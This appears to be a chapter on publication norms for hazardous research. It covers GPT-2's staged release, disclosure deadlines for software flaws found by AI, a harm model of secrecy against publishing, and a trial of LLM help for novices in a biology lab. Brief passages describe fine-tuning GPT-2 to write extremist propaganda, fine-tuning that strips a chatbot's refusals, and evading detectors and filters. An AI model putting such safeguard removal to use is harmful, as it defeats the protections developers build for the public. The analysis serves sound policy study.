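OpenAI may not have planned all four steps from the start. In November the company referred to its "original staged release plan", but MIT Technology Review reported that it had adopted the policy only in May, after first deciding to withhold the full version. The difference matters a little because critics of the February decision were responding to a refusal, with no promised date for the rest.

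OpenAI used the time to let four outside institutions study the 774-million-parameter model and the unreleased full model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's technical report, sets out the terms of these partnerships, which included a 30-day safety review of the partners' papers.

Researchers at Cornell University studied how easily such text fools people. In one test, 72% of readers judged articles written with GPT-2 to be credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would, so the result reflects a human working with the model more than the model alone. The team later asked people to rate text from three sizes of GPT-2 for credibility on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model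 6.91. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model.

A terrorism research center at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked for ways to misuse GPT-2. Its researchers fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a small set of chosen texts) and got it to produce propaganda for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. Anyone who downloaded the weights could do the same. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect GPT-2's writing after fine-tuning.

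Detection was difficult. In August OpenAI estimated that a usable detector would probably have to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. The one it released in November detected about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on without other evidence. OpenAI also acknowledged that publishing the detector helped people who wanted to evade it.

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and its technical report discusses replications in Munich and at Brown University. The Brown researchers published a full-size copy late that month, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. After that, withholding GPT-2 could no longer keep a model of that size from attackers. By then the chip company Nvidia had also trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2.

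Some developers followed OpenAI's example. The AI company Hugging Face decided not to release a large version of its conversational model. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington at first withheld the largest versions of Grover, a model that wrote fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. But the Allen Institute also ran a website where anyone could have Grover write a fake article on any topic, so the public had access to this capability even without the weights.

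When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on November 5 (Synced, 2019), it had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because the public had only the smaller models until the end of August, so OpenAI's monitoring could reveal little about the one it feared most. In *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, Hagendorff (2019) added that OpenAI had mainly watched online communities, where it could not see private plans or the work of skilled, well-funded attackers. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

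### The case against OpenAI, and the reply

Academic researchers had objected within hours of the February announcement. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described their reaction as largely negative. Many said the model was nothing special and OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. In tweets collected by the technology site Packt Hub, the AI researcher Mark Riedl called the announcement "a win-win-win for OpenAI", because withholding good work made it look more impressive, prevented replication and let the company talk about saving the world. Anima Anandkumar, another AI researcher, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science, and pointed out that other groups were working on similar models.

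Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI was seeking publicity, as it was accused of doing. A company can sincerely fear misuse and also enjoy the attention. But the publicity worked against OpenAI's stated aim. It created what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because a large audience learned from it that language models might be good for disinformation.

The complaint about exclusion is easier to assess. OpenAI chose the four institutions that could study the full model before its release, and other academics could not test OpenAI's claims on the same model unless they built a copy. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) adds that outside auditors in this arrangement may fear losing their early access if they publish something unflattering, and it proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets a model early.

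OpenAI's defenders could support its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model without showing that the model was dangerous. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could progress sustainably only if developers considered the impact and misuse of what they released. OpenAI made a related argument in November, when it said it had kept to its release schedule, even though larger models were already public, to give developers of future powerful models a "test case" of a complete staged release.

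OpenAI and others learned from this rehearsal that outsiders could replicate the model within months, that detection lagged behind generation, and that partners could find a route to misuse before release. But because the model proved fairly harmless, researchers who thought the first warning exaggerated had a reason to discount the next one.

### What the two sides disagreed about

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, tried to make the argument more precise. They accepted that some people value openness for its own sake and will oppose any restriction, but suspected that most of the disagreement came from different beliefs about three factual questions.

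Researchers deciding whether to hold work back have to weigh the risk that publication will help malicious people against the risk that secrecy will leave a few wealthy companies and countries in control of AI. Restriction may not work, because someone else may soon build and release the same thing, but even a short delay may be worthwhile if defenders use it. If researchers expect much more dangerous systems soon, they also have reason to practice holding work back now.

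The GPT-2 dispute involved all three. Someone who thought the model harmless could still support withholding it as practice for later models, and someone who thought it dangerous could oppose withholding it because others would build copies anyway. Arguing about "openness" in general would not have helped these two people find out where they disagreed.

Whittlestone and Ovadya also listed five questions that any new publication norms would have to answer:

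- What options are there for releasing research?
- Under what circumstances should researchers use each one?
- What process should lead to the decision?
- Who should take part in it?
- Who should manage and pay for all this?

They divided the first question into what to release, when, and to whom, much as US biosecurity guidance later did. They noted that AI researchers were already making these choices, since few always published everything needed to run or easily replicate their systems. Their reasons for withholding material were often practical or commercial. Google's policy was to review research for potential abuse before sharing it, weighing the benefits against the harms and considering how unusual the work was and what could reduce the danger.

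The later questions on the list are about institutions, which were much less developed in AI than in biology or computer security. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggested assessing risk at the start of a project, as the Fink committee had wanted biologists to do. They recognized that this would be harder in AI because much of the research develops general capabilities with many possible uses.

### Hagendorff's review parameters

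Hagendorff addressed the narrower problem of how a reviewer should judge a particular piece of work. He proposed five parameters, borrowing from existing frameworks for dual-use technology. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the invented model that predicts how a virus could escape antibodies.

| Parameter | What the reviewer asks | The invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of harm | Would misuse hurt a few people or a whole society? | Potentially a whole society, if it led to an outbreak |
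| Imminence | Could someone obtain and use this soon? | The predictions soon, a working virus much later |
| Ease of access | Can people buy or download what they need? | Yes, if the group publishes the weights |
| Skill needed | Could a beginner do it, or only an expert? | A beginner might run the model, but building the virus takes an expert |
| Awareness | Would anyone foresee or notice the misuse? | Virologists could foresee it, but might not notice it on a private computer |

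A reviewer can't simply add up the answers, because greater harm makes a result more worrying, a need for great skill makes it less so, and Hagendorff gave no weights or thresholds for combining them. His parameters work better as a checklist for discussion than as a way to reach a verdict. He also suggested asking how likely the harm is, whether it would be permanent, and whether anyone could trace its source or compensate for it.

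Hagendorff acknowledged that his proposed remedies could fail. Scientists who assess their own papers may play down the risks in order to publish. Teaching people about dangers can give attackers ideas, and a code of conduct can become a "figleaf" that protects an organization from criticism. He also cited two mathematicians who had asked colleagues whether they would publish a dangerous algorithm, such as one that could break encryption. The colleagues typically answered that they would post it online immediately, because they had a right to publish their work.

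He also challenged the argument that restraint is pointless because "someone else will" do the same research. He replied that someone else only might, and that restraint can spread by example. The events of 2019 support both sides, since several developers imitated OpenAI's caution, but one group was enough to make a full-size copy public.

In the same year that OpenAI held back GPT-2, the developers of Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players, published an outline of its algorithm but not the complete code. They wanted to avoid harming the poker community and online poker companies. Unlike OpenAI, they could identify who would be harmed and roughly how.

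### The Partnership on AI and the conferences

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include competing companies, universities and civil society groups, held a dinner with OpenAI soon after the GPT-2 announcement to discuss publication norms. It then started a project on these norms, which led to a white paper in 2021. The paper made six recommendations for individual researchers, leaders of research organizations, and conferences and journals, because none of these groups could change the norms alone.

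The Partnership had found that coordinated disclosure did not transfer easily from computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in a Microsoft product knows to tell Microsoft, but someone who works out how to make realistic fake video has no equivalent company to tell, because the weakness lies in human eyesight. Researchers who build detectors might want to know, but anyone can claim to be one, and checking those claims takes time. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined this difference between the fields in more detail.

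The Partnership drafted questions for researchers to ask before publishing: who might misuse the work and whether they have the money and skill to do so, how much it would cost to fine-tune the model for harm, and how soon another group would make the same discovery. It also suggested that a group could delay release until a safeguard was ready, until a fixed date, or until an outside event, such as a competitor getting close to the same result. To avoid losing credit while they waited, researchers could publish a cryptographic hash of the paper, a digital fingerprint that would later prove they had written it by the date the hash appeared.

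Research organizations could set up internal reviews, with a quick route for low-risk work so that researchers would not try to avoid the process. The Partnership thought incentives could bias these reviews toward or against publication. Researchers need publications, and companies gain users by giving software away, but a company may also hide a valuable result and call this responsible. For difficult cases, the Partnership proposed a shared pool of outside experts, including security specialists and social scientists, who would sign confidentiality agreements.

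Conferences have particular influence in machine learning because researchers publish much of their most important work there. In 2018 a group of computer scientists proposed that authors describe the likely harms of their work as well as its benefits, and that reviewers feel free to reject a paper if its effects were mostly negative and it offered no way to reduce the harm. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began requiring authors to consider the broader positive and negative social impacts of their research.

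This was much weaker than the review biologists face before an experiment. Authors wrote the assessment themselves, after finishing the work, and the Partnership noted that researchers are rarely trained to assess risk. A public list of possible misuses might also help an attacker who lacked ideas, so the Partnership raised the possibility that authors could submit the discussion of risks privately with the paper. A conference that requires authors to publish all their data could even discourage caution by rejecting a group that had withheld some of it for good reason.

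### What lasted

Staged release continued after GPT-2, although it proved easy to disrupt. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only as a hosted model in 2022 and planned to release the weights later. Someone leaked the weights after 12 days. Serious research into a system's social effects generally takes weeks, months or sometimes years, so the leak left very little time for it.

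Hosted access has lasted better, partly because it is also how many AI companies make money. In 2026 companies still sell the use of models whose weights they keep, and some give selected organizations early access to their strongest systems. Outside testing before release has also continued. Other developers still publish their weights for anyone to download, so each developer still chooses whether to follow these practices.

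## When does publishing help attackers more than defenders?

OpenAI borrowed the term "responsible disclosure" from computer security to describe its handling of GPT-2, and many of its critics borrowed their arguments from the same field. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, argued that researchers needed access to such models to guard against misuse, as they do in security research. One of the Brown students who copied GPT-2 pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether such arguments hold outside computer security. The arguments assume that knowing about an attack also helps people build a defense, which is truer in some fields than in others.

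Shevlane and Dafoe's framework for checking this assumption covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out the scientific and economic benefits of publishing, so a paper could help attackers more than defenders and still be worth publishing.

### What tips the balance

Publication does little extra harm if attackers would have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out a third possibility, that another research group will publish the same thing, because every group could use that excuse. They advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This advice is more useful to a field that is setting norms than to a single group whose rivals have already decided to publish.

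Attackers must also notice a published result, understand it, and have the other skills and equipment needed to use it. Publication therefore gives the most help to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Who these people are depends on what is released. A paper's central insight mostly helps highly skilled groups that had not quite reached it, code helps less skilled ones, and model weights help people who can't afford to train a model. Defensive knowledge can sometimes help attackers too, since a forger can learn from a detector's design what to avoid.

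Defenders, too, may already know about the danger. A warning is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody had noticed the one being disclosed, but it adds little when a technology has one obvious misuse. It also helps only if someone acts on it, so one factor in the framework is how many more people would work on a defense because of the publication.

Sometimes defenders have no good defense to build. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He wrote that the only simple way to fully prevent the attack was to give up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme example, because a centrifuge blueprint helps a country enrich uranium but does not help its neighbor build a better bunker.

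Even if a defense exists, it has to reach the people who need it. A website's owner can fix a flaw for every visitor at once, but fixing a flawed lock design means replacing locks building by building.

The framework has no scores or weights, so two people can agree about every factor and still disagree about whether to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend using it to compare several ways of releasing the same work, such as publishing a paper with or without its code.

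### Coordinated disclosure

Openness has usually worked well for software flaws. In coordinated disclosure, the finder first warns the vendor (the company or volunteers responsible for the software) and usually waits until a patch is out before publishing the details. *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (Evans, Grosse and colleagues, 2010) contrasted this practice with "full disclosure", in which the finder tells everyone at once. Finders often set a deadline for publication, because a vendor that could postpone it forever would have little reason to hurry.

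Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders more than attackers. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers may well find the flaw anyway, since that is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. The legal scholar Peter Swire, whom they cite, argued that software flaws are hard to keep secret and that knowing about them prompts programmers to fix the code. An army has no such reason to reveal where its land mines are, because outsiders have little to teach it.

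The best-known deadlines are those of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software. In 2020 the team said that 97.7% of the flaws it reported were fixed by vendors within 90 days, according to Security Magazine. That is a good record, but it is unclear how much the deadline contributed, because there is no comparison group of reports without one.

A patch protects people only once they install it, and the delay before they do is called the patch gap. Willis (2025), a member of Project Zero, described an additional, earlier delay, when a supplier has a fix ready but other companies that build its code into their products have yet to ship it.

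### How AI changed the deadlines

From 2021, Google's Project Zero team followed its *90+30 policy*, which gave a vendor 90 days to patch a flaw. If the vendor met that deadline, the team published the details 30 days after the patch. If not, the team generally published at day 90, although it could allow 14 more days for a patch that was nearly ready. Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) describes an addition that July, under which the team would publicly name the vendor, the product and the deadline within a week of reporting each flaw.

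OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left disclosure timelines open-ended by default because the company expected its models to find more flaws, and more complex ones, that could take longer to fix.

In November 2026, Project Zero and the AI company Anthropic shortened their deadlines for disclosing vulnerabilities. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero would publish each vulnerability a fixed number of days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor had a patch. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced shorter deadlines for vulnerabilities that its Claude models find. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* compares the two policies.

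| Whose deadline, and when it applies | Time before publication if there is no patch | Wait after a patch before full details |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | 30 days |
| Project Zero, since November 13, 2026 | 90 days | None |
| Project Zero, from February 2, 2027 | 60 days | None |
| Project Zero, from January 3, 2028 | 30 days | None |
| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | 90 days | 45 days |
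| Anthropic, reports from January 1, 2027 | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others | 30 days |

At first, Project Zero's new rule gives a vendor that patches quickly more time before a flaw becomes public. A flaw patched on day 47 now becomes public on day 90 instead of day 77. But in 2028 it would become public on day 30, 17 days before the patch, unless the vendor had started patching faster by then.

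Silvanovich argued that language models make it more likely that several people, including malicious ones, will find the same flaw while it is still secret. She also thought attackers could now work out a flaw almost immediately by studying its patch, so waiting another 30 days to publish the details gives users a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero was also finding several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year, and could no longer negotiate with vendors about each one.

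Some cases support her. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how the security researcher Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let customers of an online store pay nothing. He was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. With a language model's help, he also turned a patch for the web framework React into a working attack in half an hour. In another case, a researcher agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw secret for five days, but others who had found the same kind of flaw published it within hours.

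Broader evidence is mixed. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports 15 times as many duplicate flaw reports as in 2023 but doesn't give the total number of reports, so we can't tell how much the chance of rediscovery has grown. *Policy Pulse* (2026) cites a finding by the security company VulnCheck that, of the flaws attackers exploited, 29% were exploited on or before the day of publication, up from 24% in 2024. However, *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's ability to find software flaws, found no noticeable change in how long vendors take to fix flaws or how soon attacks follow disclosure. Project Zero's schedule therefore seems to be based partly on a prediction of what attackers will do next.

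The evidence that repairs are falling behind is clearer. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that as of May 22, 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in open-source software and knew of patches for 97. By November 2, it had reported 5,087 and knew of patches for 629 (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reports without a known patch tripled to 4,458. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports without an independent check, so some of these describe no real flaw and need no patch. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, analyzed 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

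*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models repair as a queue that grows if flaws arrive faster than an organization can deal with them. A shorter deadline does not by itself speed up repairs. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". Vendors also told Project Zero that abruptly shortening its deadlines would expose unfixed flaws and could push them to fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones. Project Zero phased in the shorter deadlines partly for these reasons.

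Anthropic's deadlines are more flexible. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows another 14 days for maintainers who are making progress. Nearly three weeks after the dashboard opened, VulnCheck noted that Anthropic had not revealed ten findings that were past the old 90-day deadline.

OpenAI has focused on who should learn about a software flaw first. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes the process OpenAI proposed after two companies independently found a flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites. Maintainers would start on a fix first. Organizations that need a head start would be told next, followed by governments and a wider group of distributors and operators. Public guidance would come after the patch. Each additional recipient can help prepare but may also leak the flaw.

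### A worked example of delay

As an illustration, suppose attackers cause H units of harm a month while they have a result and nobody has deployed a defense. Suppose also that if researchers publish the result, attackers have it at once and defenders deploy a defense 3 months later. The total harm from publishing is then 3H.

If the researchers withhold it, the harm starts only when attackers rediscover it. Suppose this takes M = 4 months on average and is equally likely in any month in which it has not already happened (an exponential distribution). If a defense takes T months, the expected harm is

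H[T − M(1 − e^(−T/M))].

The part subtracted from T is the average number of harmless months that secrecy buys.

| Situation | Harm if published | Expected harm if withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy slows the defense to 6 months | 3H | 2.9H |
| The defense still takes 3 months | 3H | 0.9H |
| No defense is possible over 60 months | 60H | 56H |

The 3-month case resembles coordinated disclosure, because the vendor knows about the flaw and can work as fast as it would if the flaw were public. In the 6-month case, secrecy also excludes people who would have helped with the defense, and this cancels nearly all the benefit of the delay. If the defense took more than about 6.1 months, publishing would do less harm than secrecy.

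In the last case, secrecy prevents only 4H of harm because attackers rediscover the result after 4 months on average and no defense stops them afterward. If rediscovery took ten years on average, secrecy would reduce the harm over the same 60 months from 60H to about 13H. When no defense exists, the case for secrecy depends heavily on how hard the result is to rediscover.

The same formula helps explain Project Zero's decision. Suppose the team publishes a flaw after one month and the patch still takes three. If rediscovery takes four months on average, publishing early raises the expected harm from 0.9H to 2.1H. If AI cuts rediscovery to one month, publishing early raises it only from 2.0H to 2.4H, because attackers would probably have had the flaw already. If the deadline makes the vendor finish the patch in one month, the expected harm would instead fall from 2.0H to 0.4H, a larger change.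 Silvanovich's view of severity also fits the formula. A more severe flaw has a larger H, which doesn't change which choice is better because it multiplies the harm from both.

The model treats one attacker who rediscovers a result as no less dangerous than everyone who could read a publication, which makes publishing look better than it often is. It also assumes that attackers can use the result immediately and that a defense stops all harm as soon as it arrives, despite the patch gap. Finally, it holds the chance of rediscovery constant, though that chance would probably rise as AI improves.

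The model also leaves out the loss to science. Suppose withholding deprives other researchers of benefits worth B a month. In the 3-month case, secrecy prevents 2.1H of harm and forgoes 3B in benefits, so it is worthwhile only if B is less than about 0.7H. With no defense over 60 months, it prevents 4H and forgoes 60B, so B would have to be less than one-fifteenth of H. Researchers will rarely know either B or H, but even a modest monthly benefit to science can outweigh the harm prevented by a long period of secrecy that attackers soon overcome.

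### A virus, a cloned voice and a hacking model

The table applies the framework to four kinds of result. The answers are rough judgments that would vary with the details. "Cyber-capable" describes a model that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

| Factor | Software flaw | Way to make a virus spread more easily | Voice-cloning method | Cyber-capable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, and perhaps sooner than before | Most would not, but a state program might | Few criminals could invent it | Probably, once other developers catch up |
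| Could they use it? | Yes, especially with ready-made attack code | Only with a laboratory and tacit knowledge | Yes, if someone releases an easy tool | Yes, and experts could do more with it |
| Who would work on a defense? | The vendor | Vaccine makers and health agencies | Banks, phone companies and employers | Maintainers of thousands of programs |
| Does a defense exist? | Usually a patch | For some viruses | Only partial ones | A patch for most individual flaws |
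| How fast does it spread? | Often quickly, through automatic updates | Slowly, through production and vaccination | Slowly, as people change their habits | Only as fast as maintainers can keep up |

Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses, such as HIV, are very hard to vaccinate against, which removes one of the main ways publication could protect people. Few attackers could make a dangerous discovery about a virus themselves, so secrecy may also last longer than it does for a software flaw. But an attacker needs laboratory skill to use the discovery, and health agencies may need the details for surveillance, as they argued in the H5N1 debate. The case for withholding is strongest when no treatment exists and defenders could do little with the details.

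Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used voice cloning to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognizing one another by voice, which is too useful to give up. Software might detect a cloned voice, but it could require monitoring calls and a lot of computation, and it could flag some real people by mistake. A company could instead make employees call back on a known number before sending money. This costs little, but every company has to adopt it separately. A public warning could encourage companies to do so without giving criminals the code.

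A model that can find software flaws can help people fix them or exploit them, so much depends on who gets the model first. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model with this ability, and gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing. This resembles coordinated disclosure, except that defenders get early access to a tool that finds flaws instead of early notice of a particular flaw. Their head start lasts only until attackers have a comparable model, and it helps only if defenders can fix the flaws they find.

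Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objects that 50 companies cannot replace the expertise of the whole research community, and calls for access for specialists in areas such as medical devices and control systems. The objection is good because those specialists might find flaws that a large software company would miss. But wider access also makes theft or misuse more likely, so a new group should get access only if it can find or fix something that existing users can't.

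### Does openness protect less in AI?

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing computer security research would. Their main reason is that AI imitates things people do, so its misuse often exploits social habits that are much harder to change than code. They also doubted that detection would solve the problem. The developers of the fake-news model Grover found that after its detector removed the articles it recognized, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

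The argument works well for voice cloning and other impersonation. It is weaker for AI as a whole, because cyber-capable models can be used to attack software, which people can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe called their analysis preliminary and relied on reasoning and selected examples. They did not count the attacks and defenses that followed actual publications, so they could not show how large the "significant fraction" is.

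The comparison with software has also changed since 2020. If attackers now find flaws sooner and use patches to build attacks within minutes, openness protects software less than Shevlane and Dafoe assumed. That would make software and AI more alike in this respect, but it would not make publishing AI research any safer.

Outside researchers can help find flaws in AI systems, as they do with ordinary software, but one flaw may affect several companies' models at once. *FLARE-AI* (2026) notes that existing disclosure arrangements have no precedent for many such cases. Until someone is responsible for fixing the flaw, publishing it may warn people without giving them a defense.

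Another objection is that some defenders need publication more than others. Shevlane and Dafoe reasoned that in some cases the defenders would be large technology companies such as Facebook, which could discover the relevant insights themselves and so gain less from publication. A hospital or a volunteer like Stenberg can't do that, and secrecy leaves them dependent on whatever the large companies choose to share. Shevlane and Dafoe also suggest that researchers put extra work into defensive tools and advice and publish those more freely than the research behind them, which would help these smaller defenders.

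## What changes when the research output is software?

Two releases can contain much the same knowledge but differ greatly in how much they help an attacker. Someone who reads a paper about a pathogen still has to make what it describes, while someone who downloads model weights has a working model. Suppose a research group has a paper listing some changes that let a virus escape antibodies, and the weights of the model that predicted them, ready to release on the same day.

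### Copying and recall

The paper and the model's weights are both easy to copy. Evo 2, an openly available model trained on genomes from across the tree of life, has a version with 7 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, that version is 14 gigabytes and takes about 19 minutes to download at 100 megabits a second. The paper takes less than a second, but its readers get only the results that the group chose to report. People who have the weights can also generate predictions that the group never made, about other changes and perhaps other viruses. Reviewers who check every prediction in the paper have therefore checked only a small part of what the model can produce.

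A research group can't take back a paper or model weights once it has released them. A journal can retract the paper, but readers keep their copies, and so does anyone who has downloaded the weights. A laboratory that has made a dangerous virus has more control, because it can destroy its samples or refuse to ship them.

Developers have little control over a model once its weights spread, as Meta found in 2023. On February 24, it announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and offered them to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the models through BitTorrent. BitTorrent users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. The company asked websites to remove copies, but people who already had the weights could keep using and sharing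 them. That July, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

Meta approved applicants for LLaMA's weights one by one, but a single leak made the weights public. The leak suggests that a group planning to share model weights with ten vaccine laboratories should first decide whether it could accept everyone having them. We can learn less from it about harm, since the public could already use ChatGPT.

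### Modification

Adapting a model can take much less effort than adapting a published laboratory method, which usually requires more laboratory work. Anyone with the model's weights can fine-tune them, as the Middlebury researchers did with GPT-2. Fine-tuning costs far less than training a model from scratch, and it can undo some of the developer's safety work, for instance by training a chatbot to stop refusing certain requests. Users who run the model on their own machines can also leave out any filters the developer would have put on a website.

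A developer can try to prevent this by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Evo 2's developers excluded the sequences of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of the protein model ESM3 also filtered their training data. Later tests, including those in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), suggest that such exclusions alone are not a dependable safeguard once anyone can modify the weights.

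Excluding data may still be worthwhile, since it may stop people who won't bother to work around it. But it also makes the model less useful to vaccine researchers, and the invented group can't do it because their model exists to predict how a virus escapes antibodies. Reviewers of any open-weight model should consider both what it does at release and what a competent person could turn it into.

### Skill and the laboratory trial

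Running the invented model takes some computing skill, but much less than building it did. Its output is only a list of changes to a virus, so a malicious user, like a malicious reader of the paper, still needs someone to do the laboratory work. By contrast, the attack code that a cyber-capable model writes may be ready to run.

Laboratory work is difficult partly because it requires tacit knowledge. A beginner may read that she should use only healthy cells, but she still has to learn what they look like and how to handle them without contaminating them. People usually learn this by watching someone experienced and by making mistakes.

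A large language model (LLM) can answer a beginner's questions while she works, which a paper can't do. According to METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew how much this would help a novice in a laboratory.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with a randomized trial. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked with a virus that laboratories use to deliver genes.

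The study randomly assigned 76 participants to have access to only the internet, and 77 to have access to both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block some dangerous requests. All participants received safety training and four hours of instruction in using LLMs. Nobody taught them the laboratory techniques, and they had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

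The main test was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus.

| Result | With LLMs | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

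The difference on the core tasks was well within what chance could produce. The difference in growing cells fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance among all participants, but met it among those who attended regularly. The LLM group also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Across four of the tasks, a larger share of the LLM group completed 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

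Because there were so few successes, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. They estimated that LLMs made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. LLMs might therefore have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely, though the evidence leans toward a modest benefit.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect on the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group to finish them. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's summary of the trial it ran, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, describes the results as a positive trend that was not statistically significant. The completion rates of 5.2%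 and 6.6% therefore don't prove that chatbots don't help.

The successes also don't measure how many novices could carry out an attack, because the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project, and some tasks were easier than they would be outside a trial. We can also learn little from the trial about trained biologists, who are better able to recognize a wrong answer and ask a useful follow-up question.

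Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, which fits the idea that people learn laboratory skills best by watching. The models' mistakes also mattered. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND later analyzed the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models often gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. A participant who followed such advice could fail even with excellent technique.

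This finding makes the trial less reassuring. Written advice may never convey some practical skills, but developers can reduce their models' mistakes. The analysis found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, but nobody has published a similar trial with those models, so we don't know how much the better advice helps novices.

Growing cells supposedly depends on tacit knowledge, but it was also easier than Hong and colleagues had expected, and more than half of the internet group managed it. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity experts risk relying too heavily on inexperience for protection, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The paper is right that "tacit knowledge" covers everything from holding a pipette to years of expert judgment. But only about 6% of all participants in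 Hong and colleagues' study finished the core tasks, which suggests that the barrier was still substantial in 2025, at least for novices working alone for eight weeks.

The trial affects decisions about pathogen papers as well as models. Editors used to consider what a reader could do with a paper and a laboratory, but now they must also consider that the reader can ask a model to explain the method and why the first attempt failed. Hong and colleagues faced the same decision about their own results, and an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national-security experts assessed the risks and authorized publication.

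### How soon someone else gets there

If the invented group withholds its weights, someone else may train a similar model. In May 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about four months. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Independent groups can take much longer to repeat a pathogen experiment, because they have to wait for cells and animals to grow. However, two teams made H5N1 transmissible between ferrets at about the same time.

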